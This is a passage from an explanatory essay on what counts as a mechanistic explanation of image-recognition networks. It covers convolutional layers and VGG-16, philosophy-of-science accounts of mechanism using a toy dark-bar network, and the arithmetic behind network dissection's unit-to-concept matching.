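# What counts as a mechanistic explanation of a neural network: stimulus correlations, internal pathways and the case of object shape

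## What is inside an image-recognition network, and what is there to explain?

An image-recognition network is a computer program that takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as wolf, husky or ski resort. Engineers choose a layout of simple arithmetic steps containing millions of adjustable numbers, then run a training procedure that adjusts those numbers on labelled pictures until most of the scores are right. Nobody writes the rules that the network uses to score a picture. The usual training collection, ImageNet, has about 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 classes. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

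Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to provide this understanding by working out what the parts of a trained network do. They disagree about what counts as success, although the parts themselves are few and simple.

### Units, weights and the rectifier

A unit takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function. In most convolutional networks that function is the rectifier, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total alone and replaces a negative one with zero:

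output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are pixel values in the first layer and the outputs of earlier units after that. Training sets the w's and b.

Without the rectifier, or something like it, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows that two such layers with weights W₁ and W₂ are equivalent to a single layer with weights W₁W₂. In that single layer, a brighter pixel at a given spot would always count for "dog" or always count against it. This would fail because the significance of a pixel depends on the pixels around it. The rectifier also makes a network harder to understand from its weights. A unit with a negative total passes on zero, so the weights leading out of it contribute nothing for that picture, though they may contribute a great deal for the next one.

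### Convolution, feature maps and pooling

In a convolutional network, each unit takes input only from a small window, and units at every position in the picture share the same weights. This small grid of shared weights is called a filter. The two restrictions reduce the number of weights the network needs. If every unit in a layer instead had its own weight for every pixel, turning a one-megapixel picture into a grid of the same size would take 10¹² weights.

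*Dive into Deep Learning* works through a small example. The picture is three pixels by three, with the values 0, 1, 2 in the top row, 3, 4, 5 in the middle and 6, 7, 8 at the bottom. The filter is two by two, with 0, 1 above 2, 3. The filter gives 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19 at the top left corner, and 25, 37 and 43 at the other three positions. These four results, arranged by position, form a feature map, which records how strongly the filter's pattern is present at each place in the picture.

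Some filters have an obvious meaning. A filter with two weights, 1 and −1, side by side, subtracts each pixel from its left-hand neighbour, so it gives zero wherever the picture is even. On a white picture (value 1) with a black bar (value 0) down the middle, it gives 1 at the left edge of the bar and −1 at the right edge. A rectifier would then turn the −1 into zero, leaving a detector for vertical edges where white changes to black from left to right. It doesn't respond to horizontal edges. In the textbook's example, a two-weight filter trained from a random start to reproduce the edge map reached 1.05 and −0.92 after ten rounds. These weights are close to 1 and −1, so anyone can tell from them what the filter does.

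In a real network, each filter has several grids of weights. A colour picture has three channels (red, green and blue), so a filter in the first layer has three grids, one for each channel. If that layer has 64 filters, it produces 64 feature maps, and every filter in the next layer has 64 grids, one for each map. In a convolutional network, a "unit" means one filter together with the map it produces.

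The network that recurs most in the dispute about explanation is VGG-16, which Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, built almost entirely from filters three pixels wide. Its 13 convolutional layers fall into five groups:

| Group | Convolutional layers | Filters in each | Size of each map | Widest area of the picture that can affect one value |
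|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 64 | 224 × 224 | 5 × 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 128 | 112 × 112 | 14 × 14 |
| 3 | 3 | 256 | 56 × 56 | 40 × 40 |
| 4 | 3 | 512 | 28 × 28 | 92 × 92 |
| 5 | 3 | 512 | 14 × 14 | 196 × 196 |

The last column gives the receptive field at the end of each group. It grows because windows stack. A value computed from a 3 × 3 window of values, each computed from its own 3 × 3 window of pixels, depends on a 5 × 5 patch of the picture. Simonyan and Zisserman point out that three layers of 3 × 3 filters cover the same 7 × 7 patch as one layer of 7 × 7 filters, with fewer weights (27 for every 49) and three rectifiers instead of one.

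These sizes are upper limits. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) found that influence falls off from the centre of the field roughly as a bell curve, so only a fraction of the field has much effect. An object may therefore fit inside a unit's receptive field even though the object's outer parts barely affect the unit's activation.

Neuroscientists use "receptive field" more loosely, to mean the region of stimulus space that makes a neuron fire, and often simply the neuron's preferred stimulus (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*). Finding this takes an experiment, or at least a search over inputs, whereas the wiring alone determines the engineer's receptive field.

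Pooling layers, which have no weights, sit between the groups. Max-pooling takes each 2 × 2 block of a feature map and keeps the largest of the four values, halving the map's height and width. This is meant to make the output less sensitive to small shifts, and the pooled value often stays the same when an edge moves by a pixel. Pooling also loses some information about position, because the pooled value shows that the edge was somewhere in the block but not where.

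The fifth pooling layer of VGG-16 outputs 512 maps of 7 × 7 values. Three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every value in the previous layer, turn these into 1,000 class scores. A final step, softmax, converts the scores into probabilities.

### Patches and attention

Vision transformers do without most of this. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the picture into square patches. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels gives 196 patches if each is 16 pixels wide. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers (768 in the smallest version) and adds a learned list that represents the patch's position. Two kinds of step then alternate. In an attention step, the network compares every patch's list with every other's, converts the comparisons into proportions, and updates each list with a blend of all the lists in those proportions.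 In the next step, ordinary units process each patch separately. One extra list, which belongs to no patch, collects information through these steps, and the final layer uses it to predict the class.

Convolutional networks and transformers differ in two ways that matter for explanation. A convolutional filter links only neighbouring positions, whereas attention can link opposite corners of the picture in the first layer. The network also computes the strength of each attention link anew for each picture instead of storing it. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that a convolutional network has the two-dimensional layout of pictures built into every layer, while a transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data.

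Transformers have not made convolutional networks obsolete. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% accuracy on ImageNet for its large transformer and 85.5% for the best convolutional network in its comparison. Researchers also still compare the older networks with brains. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) tests VGG-16 and two other classic convolutional networks alongside two transformers. Most of the argument about shape has also been about convolutional networks.

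### Every number known

VGG-16 has 138,357,544 weights and biases (about 520 megabytes), by the count in *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017). Anyone can download them, feed in a photograph, record every intermediate value, change any weight and run the network again. Barrett and colleagues compare this with the position of neuroscientists, who would greatly value a complete wiring diagram, simultaneous recordings from every cell and a history of everything the animal had seen. Researchers who study artificial networks have all of this but still lack a good account of how the networks work.

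Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects. People understand those lines, but nobody, they write, can say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights and the elementary operations. One could print out the whole calculation by which a photograph got the label "wolf". The printout would be correct and complete, but it would run to billions of multiplications, with nothing to mark which of them mattered or what they had in common with those for another photograph of a wolf.

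In their view, we lack a compressed description of these networks. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to play it perfectly. No one has found such rules for Go. They suspect that recognising objects is more like Go, because the visual world is full of particulars that no short rule captures. They cite attempts to shrink ImageNet networks, which stall at around 100,000 free parameters, still far too many for a person to read.

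This is a serious argument against finding a description of the *whole* network that is short and also works. But an explanation of one ability could be much smaller than the network, just as the two-weight edge filter makes sense by itself. Whether the abilities people care about can be separated this way is an empirical question, and Lillicrap and Kording accept that a network trained on ImageNet may one day be explained. The direct approach is also still in use. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) gives a language model the weights of a network as text, with no means of running the network, and compares the task to reading a program.

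### Four things one may want explained

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier's input was the first pooled feature maps of Inception, a Google network. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

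One may want to explain a single decision, such as why a network classified a husky as a wolf. Ribeiro and colleagues developed a method that marks the regions of a picture that contribute most to the classification, and tested it with 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing the marked regions, 12 of the students mentioned snow as a possible cue and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it. The marked regions clearly improved the students' understanding, but Ribeiro and colleagues warn that explaining one prediction is not enough to judge the model as a whole.

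Explaining a unit's response involves two questions: which pictures raise the unit's output, and what in the weights and earlier units makes it respond to those pictures. The edge filter's two weights are enough to answer both. A filter in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 4,608 weights, which apply to 512 maps that themselves need explaining. A researcher can know which pictures such a filter responds to and still have no idea how the weights and earlier units produce that response.

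The thing to explain may also be an ability that holds across many images, such as telling wolves from huskies or recognising a teapot in any colour. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish why a model made a particular decision from how it solves a general class of problems, and they reserve the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work on the second question. The explanation "It goes by the snow" is general and predicts the bad classifier's answers well, but it names only a feature of the pictures. It doesn't explain how arithmetic on feature maps comes to track snow.

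Finally, one may ask how training produced the ability. For the husky classifier, we can answer without looking inside the network, because snow separated the classes perfectly in those 20 photographs. Lillicrap and Kording think explanations of this kind are the best available for now. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) describes the same outlook, in which a network is explained by its architecture, training objective and learning rule, and its specific computations emerge from them. However, these three factors do not determine what each unit does. Barrett and colleagues cite a comparison of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Groups of units in the different networks carried overlapping information, but the individual units differed. Finding out what a given unit contributes therefore requires examining the particular network.

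### The dispute

Sensitivity to the shape of objects is an ability in this sense, and two papers that both study VGG-16 disagree about how to explain it. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) compare the places where a unit is most active with the places where a picture contains a tree, an aeroplane or another nameable thing, and label the unit with the concept that fits best. They switch units off to test whether a unit that is active on trees has a causal role or reflects a spurious correlation. In *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024) reply that recording which stimuli make units respond does not explain how a network becomes so sensitive to the shape of objects. They argue that even a strong match between units and objects is a statistical finding, not an account of the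 network's inherent operation, and they propose following individual pixels through the filters instead. Since Bau and colleagues intervene on the network as well as observing it, the disagreement cannot be only about correlation and cause, and also concerns what an explanation must contain once we know that a unit matters.

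## What makes an explanation of a neural network mechanistic?

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what an explanation needs beyond showing that some part matters. Most of them had cells and brains in mind, but interpretability researchers have begun to adapt their answers to neural networks. The distinctions are hard to draw in a network with 138 million weights, so it helps to use an example small enough to check by hand.

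### A network that finds dark bars

Take a picture of three pixels in a row, l, m and r, each with a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Two units take input from it:

A = max(0, l − m)

B = max(0, r − m)

Unit A is the edge filter with weights 1 and −1, and B is its mirror image. Each is positive when the middle pixel is darker than the neighbour on that side. An output unit adds the two, with a bias of −1:

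output = max(0, A + B − 1)

If the pixels are white, black, white, then A and B are both 1 and so is the output. A single edge brings the sum only to 1, which the bias cancels. The output is 0 for the other seven patterns of black and white pixels, so the network detects a dark bar one pixel wide. We can now add a unit, D = l + m + r, which measures brightness and has zero weight to the output.

The example is invented. Its advantage is that we know the whole mechanism beforehand and can see which explanations find it.

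### From correlation to mechanism

Much of this debate starts from the work of Wesley Salmon, who at first analysed explanation statistically. On that view, X helps to explain Y if learning X changes the probability of Y (P(Y | X) ≠ P(Y)). Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example of what this leaves out. A reported shark attack might let us predict above-average ice cream sales with 85% confidence, but only because hot weather causes both.

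Suppose we slide the bar network across a collection of photographs and find that its output is higher for photographs of railings. Railings are statistically relevant to the output, so we can use them to predict it. But a barcode would raise the output just as much, and we have learned nothing about A or B.

Salmon came to hold that an explanation must place an event in the causal structure of the world. He identified causal processes partly by their ability to carry a mark. A red filter in front of a spotlight turns the rest of the beam red, whereas a dab of red paint on the wall does not travel with the moving spot. A change to pixel l passes through A to the output, so by this test l is causally connected to the output, while the label "railings" in a researcher's spreadsheet is not.

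Researchers who compare networks with brains often still use "explain" in a statistical sense, reporting that a network explains a certain share of the variance in their recordings. In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Thompson points out that this share measures prediction, and that the variance may have no causal connection with the ability researchers want to understand.

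Machamer, Darden and Craver (*Thinking About Mechanisms*, 2000) thought that even Salmon's later account left out most of what biologists know about how things work. They define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. One of their examples is how the inside of a nerve ending becomes more positive. A voltage change spreading along the cell pushes on positive charges in a protein helix, which turns and opens a channel. Another stretch of the protein moves into the channel, where its charges let only sodium through, and sodium ions flow into the cell. If we draw a mechanism as a row of letters joined by arrows, the arrows stand for activities like these, and the explanation has a gap wherever nobody can name the activity.

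In the bar network, the entities are pixels, units and weights, and the activities are subtracting, rectifying and adding. Organisation matters even in a network this small. If we swap the two filters, applying the mirror-image filter to the left pair of pixels and the original filter to the right pair, the two units compute max(0, m − l) and max(0, m − r). The network then detects a white bar on black instead of a black bar on white, although each filter still performs the same operation.

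### Which parts belong?

Unit D is inside the bar network, and its value falls from 3 to 2 when a black bar appears on a white picture, but it plays no part in detecting the bar. We need a way to tell parts like A from parts like D.

James Woodward's account of causation supplies half of what makes an explanation mechanistic. X is causally relevant to Y if intervening on X could change Y, provided that the intervention affects Y only through X. Setting A's value directly is therefore a better intervention on A than darkening the middle pixel, which also changes B.

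In 2007 Carl Craver extended the idea to parts and wholes with his mutual manipulability test. A component belongs to a mechanism if it is part of the system, if changing the component changes the system's behaviour, and if changing the behaviour changes the component. Critics including Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter replied that the last condition makes no sense as a causal claim, because the component's activity is part of the behaviour and nothing causes its own parts. For example, speaking a sentence does not cause someone to speak its first half, since speaking the first half is part of speaking the sentence.

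Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, accept that wholes and parts do not cause one another, and restate the test so that it does not require such causation. Their example is a roundworm that backs away when someone taps its head. An experimenter can silence a touch neuron and see whether a tap still makes the worm reverse, stimulate the neuron without a tap, or tap the worm and record from the neuron. Each of these is an ordinary causal experiment. If all three succeed, the neuron's activity lies causally between the tap and the reversal, which in their view is what makes the neuron a component.

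Unit A passes the test. When a bar appears, A rises from 0 to 1. If we hold A at 0 while the bar is there, the output drops to 0. If the pixels are black, black, white and we force A to 1, the output rises to 1. Unit D also changes when the bar appears, but the output stays the same whatever value we force D to take.

Craver and colleagues add a matching condition, which requires the values that an experimenter forces on a component to overlap with those it takes when the mechanism runs normally. In the bar network, for example, A never exceeds 1 on any real picture. If an experimenter forces A to 2 on a blank white picture, the output becomes 1, which wrongly suggests that A can signal a bar by itself. A researcher could make the same mistake with a unit in VGG-16, since the software doesn't prevent it.

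They offer the test as sufficient but not necessary. For example, forcing A to 1 on an all-black picture has no effect because B is still 0, but that doesn't mean A is irrelevant.

### Redescribing and explaining

A formula can fit a system's behaviour perfectly without describing what is inside the system. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a mathematical model explains a phenomenon, rather than merely redescribing it, only if elements of the model plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. The variables should correspond to components, activities or features of their organisation, and the dependencies among variables should correspond to causal relations among the components.

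Consider this rival account of the bar network:

output = max(0, l + r − m − 1)

For black and white pixels, the formula gives the right answer in all eight cases, and it is shorter than the true account. But none of its terms corresponds to A or B, so it describes what the network does with such pictures but not how the network does it. Once we allow grey pixels, the formula and the network can give different outputs. If a bar of value 0.5 lies between two white pixels, A and B are both 0.5 and the network outputs 0, whereas the formula gives 0.5.

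According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), Kaplan and Craver require only that a model convey *some* information about the underlying mechanism, although readers have often taken them to demand every detail or to think that more detail is always better. For example, one can describe the bar network as "compare the middle with each neighbour, and require both neighbours to be lighter" without giving any weights.

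*Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (Ross, 2014) raises a more serious objection and argues that not all explanations in neuroscience are mechanistic. As Thompson describes the case, many neurons with quite different molecular make-up have the same relation between input current and firing rate. Mathematicians can show that they all reduce to one simple model by discarding the details in which they differ. This looks like a good explanation of why such different cells behave alike. But it doesn't explain how any one of them works, so it is better seen as an answer to a different question than as a counterexample. Someone asking why differently built networks end up with the same ability might want this kind of explanation.

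The three levels that David Marr set out in 1982 for the study of vision help to classify these accounts. The computational level covers what task a system performs and why its strategy suits that task. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its input and the steps it takes to reach the output. The implementation level covers the physical machinery. The bar network and the rival formula perform the same task on black and white pictures, so they agree at the computational level. They differ at the algorithmic level because only the network finds edges as an intermediate step. Ayonrinde and Jaburi put the weights, and the hardware that multiplies them, at the implementation level. We already know essentially everything at that level, and they look for explanations at the two levels above.

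### Four conditions for networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose that an explanation counts as mechanistic interpretability if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

"Model-level" means that the explanation concerns the network itself and not the software around it. If a program rings a bell whenever the bar network's output exceeds 0.5, the bell and the threshold belong to the larger system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that this condition partly reflects how the field happened to develop. It matters more for chatbots than for image classifiers.

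An ontic explanation refers to real things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of someone explaining that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. This explanation runs from cause to effect, but it isn't ontic because there is no aether. A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the process step by step without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" is ontic but not causal-mechanistic, because it refers to real things but contains no steps.

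In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) explain "falsifiable" as yielding testable predictions. The two accounts of the bar network meet this criterion, because one predicts an output of 0 for the grey bar and the other predicts 0.5.

The ontic condition is the hardest to apply because nobody has an independent test of whether a feature that researchers describe is really in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead use an argument that philosophers use to defend belief in electrons: if an explanation predicts the network's activity well at every layer, and interventions on that activity have the expected effects, it would be a miracle if the explanation were far from the truth. This is a fair reason to believe a successful explanation, but a weaker reason to believe that there is only one, which they also hold. Their companion paper opens with a case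 in which two teams analysing the same algorithmic task gave apparently valid but incompatible mechanistic explanations of the same model.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if its outputs agree with the network's. It has explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps agree too, meaning that over a stated range of inputs, the values it gives for each layer closely match those the network computes there. The rival formula has perfect behavioural faithfulness on black and white pictures but no explanatory faithfulness, because it has no intermediate steps to compare. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that how close the match must be, and how it is measured, depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who has to guarantee that a system is safe needs a closer match than someone who wants to nudge its behaviour.

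### From "it matters" to "this is what it does"

These conditions describe a finished explanation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) focus more on how researchers reach one and where they tend to conclude too much. They draw on neuroscience, where researchers have been making the same mistakes for longer.

A system can represent information without using it. Unit D's activity predicts the brightness of the picture perfectly, but brightness never affects the output through D. Hu and colleagues cite a similar finding that researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

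Another mistake is to confuse causal relevance with causal role. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the particular operation it performs. Ablation, which means removing a component's contribution (by setting its value to zero, for instance), can show that A is relevant. When the picture contains a dark bar, ablating A makes the output fall from 1 to 0. But the same would happen if A were a unit with a constant value of 1 that merely helped the sum exceed the threshold. We can tell the two apart by blackening the left pixel, because A and the output would both fall to 0 if A were an edge detector, but both would stay at 1 if A were constant.

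When experimenters briefly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird stops singing at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the song worsens for a while and then recovers. The brief silencing disrupts circuits further along, so the immediate loss of song is a poor guide to what the region itself does. Hu and colleagues report a comparable effect in language models, where later components can partly compensate for one that researchers have removed.

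Knowing what every component does is not enough to know how the components are organised. The two versions of the bar network, one for dark bars and one for white, contain the same filters in the same roles but are organised differently. Hu and colleagues give the example of a mouse preparing a movement, when neurons in both halves of its brain are active. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area on one side, its activity soon returned to the pattern it would have had without the interruption. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. So either half can hold the plan and restore it to the other, which could not be worked out from a list of what individual neurons do.

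Hu and colleagues also warn against assuming that the parts researchers have tools to study are the parts that matter. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode what task an animal was doing after excluding all the neurons that responded selectively to it. Single units are sometimes the right parts, and Hu and colleagues cite work by Bau and colleagues as evidence. But whether units, groups of units or something else best explain an ability is a hypothesis to test. Sometimes something more abstract, such as an algorithm, is more stable than any of these. Hu and colleagues cite studies of language models in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant over training and across model sizes while the components that carried it out changed.

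Switching units off can establish that they are causally relevant, but it does not establish their causal role or organisation, which are missing from the dispute over VGG-16.

### If every weight is part of the mechanism

An obvious objection is that this makes mechanistic explanation too easy. A trained network is a mechanism by any definition, and we already have a complete description of it, so printing out the weights would seem to be explanation enough.

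Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss such a printout, which traces every step the network takes on a given input. They call it the straightforward explanation. It amounts to a formal proof that the network gives its output for that input. It also seems to meet all four of their conditions, since it is about the network, refers to real parts, has no gaps and makes predictions. It even has perfect explanatory faithfulness, because its intermediate values are the network's own. The definition alone therefore does not exclude it.

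They exclude it, arguing that good explanations compress. We understand a swinging pendulum because an equation and a starting position replace an endless table of positions. They add that compression alone is not enough, since zipping a file doesn't help anyone understand it. In the bar network, the rival formula is shorter than the true account but wrong about the mechanism, so brevity can only decide between accounts that are already faithful.

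Another reply is that a full list of weights includes irrelevant ones. Craver and colleagues insist that every mechanism is a mechanism *for* something. A worm has mechanisms for turning, feeding and so on, but no single mechanism of the worm as a whole. A list of all the weights in the bar network includes those of D, which are irrelevant to how the network finds bars. Likewise, a printout of VGG-16 includes weights that are irrelevant to how it recognises a teapot.

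A mechanistic explanation can leave out some detail. Machamer and colleagues note that each field stops at parts it regards as unproblematic. Molecular biologists, for example, do not usually use quantum physics to explain a chemical bond. They also work with schemata such as "DNA → RNA → protein", which leave out nearly everything and can be filled in when necessary. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, in *Explanatory models in neuroscience, part 1* (2024), require an abstract description to keep enough detail to be "runnable", so that it produces the behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt this requirement for networks and ask for something like pseudocode that one could turn into a working program. "It detects edges and then combines them" is too vague to meet this requirement, but "Subtract the middle from each neighbour, set negative results to zero, add the two, subtract one, and set the total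 to zero if it is negative" meets it.

This seems to me the right answer to the triviality objection, although whether an explanation qualifies is still a matter of degree. It has to be detailed enough to run and short enough that a person can see why it works. Such an explanation may not exist for every ability.

### Explaining a network by its training

Richards, Lillicrap and colleagues, in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (2019), instead propose explaining neural systems by their architecture, the objective they learn to improve, and the rule by which they learn. Lillicrap and Kording take a similar view of artificial networks.

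Salmon distinguished etiological explanations, which give the history that led to something, from constitutive ones, which describe what it consists of. A balloon expands because someone heated it (etiological) and because the gas molecules inside move faster and strike the walls harder (constitutive). These explanations are compatible. Similarly, training explains why a network has one ability rather than another, and the mechanism explains how the network exercises that ability.

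Knowing how a network was trained may not tell us which mechanism it learned. Suppose we train a small two-layer network on the eight black and white pictures until it makes no mistakes. If its first-layer filters are three pixels wide, it could end up with units A and B, or with a single unit that computes the rival formula and passes the result on. The objective, data, layout and score are the same in both cases, but the two networks treat a grey bar differently. To know what such a network will do outside its training data, we have to look inside it or test it there.

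Explaining a network by its training is still often the better choice. Once we know that every wolf in the wolf and husky classifier's training set stood in snow, we know most of what we would want to know before using it. A functional analysis, which breaks an ability down into simpler abilities without locating them, can be helpful in the same way. Thompson reports that mechanists regard such analyses as sketches of how a system might work, while functionalists hold that they can be complete explanations. When every value in a network is available, there seems to be little reason to settle for a sketch if a fuller explanation is possible.

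### Is full understanding worth pursuing?

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that modern AI models are complex systems, like the weather or a brain. They say it may be impossible to explain a terabyte of weights briefly enough for a person to grasp. They would rather start from large-scale patterns in a model's activity and move to finer detail only as needed.

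In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind turn away from the goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. Their change of direction carries some weight because they had spent years on the bottom-up approach. They propose choosing problems that matter for safety, trying the simplest method first, and judging progress by performance on tasks with checkable results. On this view, a partial understanding that helps someone catch a misbehaving model is more valuable than an elegant circuit with no practical use.

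The case for the more ambitious aim rests on inputs that nobody has tried. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the space of possible inputs is too large for any description of behaviour to cover, so it will leave regions out or blur them together, and is likely to fail where the stakes are highest. The grey bar is a small example of this. They concede that their programme depends on "explanatory optimism", the conjecture that people can understand most of what is important in how a network works. If networks rely heavily on "alien concepts" that no one could translate into human terms, the programme fails. They offer no argument that the conjecture is true, and call on others to state it precisely and prove or refute it.

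Hendrycks and Hiscott have the stronger argument about whole models, at least for now. Their objection has much less force against explaining one ability in an image classifier, where the relevant part of the network may be small. The pragmatists test whether a method is useful, but a method can be useful without revealing a mechanism, as the marked regions were to the students who noticed the snow. A correct account of a mechanism may also have no immediate use. Anyone who asks *how* a network comes to be sensitive to shape is asking for the mechanism, whether or not the answer is useful.

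### What to ask of an explanation

Few explanations of real networks are complete, and one with gaps can still be a good sketch. Researchers who offer a mechanistic explanation should be able to do the following, and it is fair to ask how far they have got with each:

- Say which ability they are explaining, and for what range of pictures.
- Identify the parts inside the network that produce it, and leave out those that do not.
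- Show that the network uses these parts, by changing them to values that they take on real pictures and finding that the behaviour changes.
- State what operation each part performs, precisely enough to exclude other operations that would give the same ablation result.
- Follow the connections from the pixels through the parts to the output, and admit any step they cannot fill in.
- Compare the intermediate values with the network's own, as well as the final answers.
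- Keep the account short enough to understand and detailed enough to run, and draw from it a prediction that could turn out to be false.

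## What does matching units to stimuli show?

Researchers who want to know what a unit does usually start by showing the network many pictures and seeing which ones make the unit respond. This method, called stimulus-response analysis, involves no changes inside the network. Neuroscientists studied single cells this way long before deep networks existed, and they learned early how it can mislead.

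### Tuning curves and preferred stimuli

To study a neuron in the primary visual cortex, an experimenter shows an animal stripes at various angles and counts how often the neuron fires at each angle. Plotting the firing rate against the angle gives a tuning curve. The curve is typically bell-shaped, and the angle at its peak is the neuron's preferred orientation.

A tuning curve covers only the features that the experimenter varied. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) give the example of a search for a neural response to the ripeness of apples. If all the ripe apples in the experiment are red and all the unripe ones are green, a response to redness will look like a response to ripeness. Including ripe green apples would expose the mistake.

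Pohl and colleagues distinguish four claims that people may be making when they say that a response represents a feature. The response is *sensitive* to the feature if one can infer the feature from it. It is *specific* to the feature if the feature accounts for most of the variation in the response. It is *invariant* to some other feature if that feature makes no difference once the first is fixed. And it is *functional* if later processing uses the information. They measure the first two as follows:

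sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

Here H(s) is the uncertainty about the feature s, H(r) is the variability of the response r, and I(s; r) is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Tuning curves and similar measurements provide evidence about sensitivity, specificity and invariance. Functionality is a causal property, and the best evidence for it comes from interfering with the response. For example, when experimenters stimulated neurons that respond most strongly to a particular direction of motion, monkeys' reports of what they saw shifted towards that direction.

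### Network dissection

Bau and colleagues automated the search for preferred stimuli in a procedure they call network dissection. They applied it to a VGG-16 trained on 1.8 million photographs to recognise 365 kinds of scene, such as ski resorts and runways, instead of the usual ImageNet objects. The procedure goes like this:

1. Run the network on photographs held back from training, and record every unit's feature map.
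2. For each unit, find the activation level that it exceeds at only 1% of positions across all the photographs.
3. Enlarge the unit's map to the size of the photograph, and highlight the area above that level.
4. Use a segmentation model, which is a separate network trained to label pixels, to mark where each of 1,825 concepts appears.
5. Score the overlap between the highlighted area and each concept, and label the unit with the concept that scores highest. Leave the unit out of the list of matches if its best score is below 4%.

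The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (area both highlighted and marked) / (area highlighted, marked or both)

The areas are totals over all the photographs. A score of 100% would mean that the unit and the concept coincide everywhere.

The last convolutional layer has 512 units, which together matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Several units often shared a label. Two layers earlier, units matched more parts (25) but only 28 object classes. The network developed units that respond to objects even though its training labels named only scenes. One of them, unit 150, matched airplanes with an IoU of 9.0%.

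### How good a match is 9%?

Suppose that airplanes fill 1% of all the pixels in the photographs. The unit also highlights 1% of them, because step 2 guarantees it. If x is the overlap, as a percentage of all pixels, then the union is 2 − x and

x / (2 − x) = 0.09, so x = 0.18 / 1.09 ≈ 0.165

About 16.5% of unit 150's highlighted area therefore lies on airplanes, and the rest lies on something else. This is still far better than chance, since a unit that highlighted places at random would have only 1% of its highlighted area on airplanes and an IoU of about 0.5%. By the same arithmetic, a unit that just reaches the 4% IoU cut-off has 7.7% of its highlighted area on the concept in its label.

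Some of the mismatch comes from the measurement. The maps in this layer are 14 × 14, so each value covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels, and the highlighted area inevitably extends past the edges of an object. The segmentation model also makes many mistakes, and its average IoU on objects is only 23.4%.

The score also depends on how common the concept is. If sky filled 30% of the pixels, a unit that highlighted only sky could score at most 1/30, or 3.3%, and would drop off the list. This makes it risky to compare scores across concepts, or to conclude that a unit without a label has no clear preference.

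Bau and colleagues also tested unit 150 on ImageNet, which shares no classes or pictures with the scene photographs. They counted a picture as an airplane if the unit's highest activation in it passed a threshold. The balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on airplanes and the accuracy on everything else, was 85.6%. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, two of which are kinds of airplane. If the unit is equally accurate on airplanes and on everything else, then given one picture from each class, it would on average label 1.7 of the 2 airplanes and 144 of the 998 other pictures as airplanes. It is fair to say that unit 150 responds to airplanes, but its response does not guarantee that a picture contains one.

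An object can also appear when the unit that matches it is inactive. In a network that generates pictures of kitchens, one unit's activity predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether the picture would contain a large window. But the network often generated large windows when that unit was inactive, which suggests that other units can produce them.

### Three units that match the same concept

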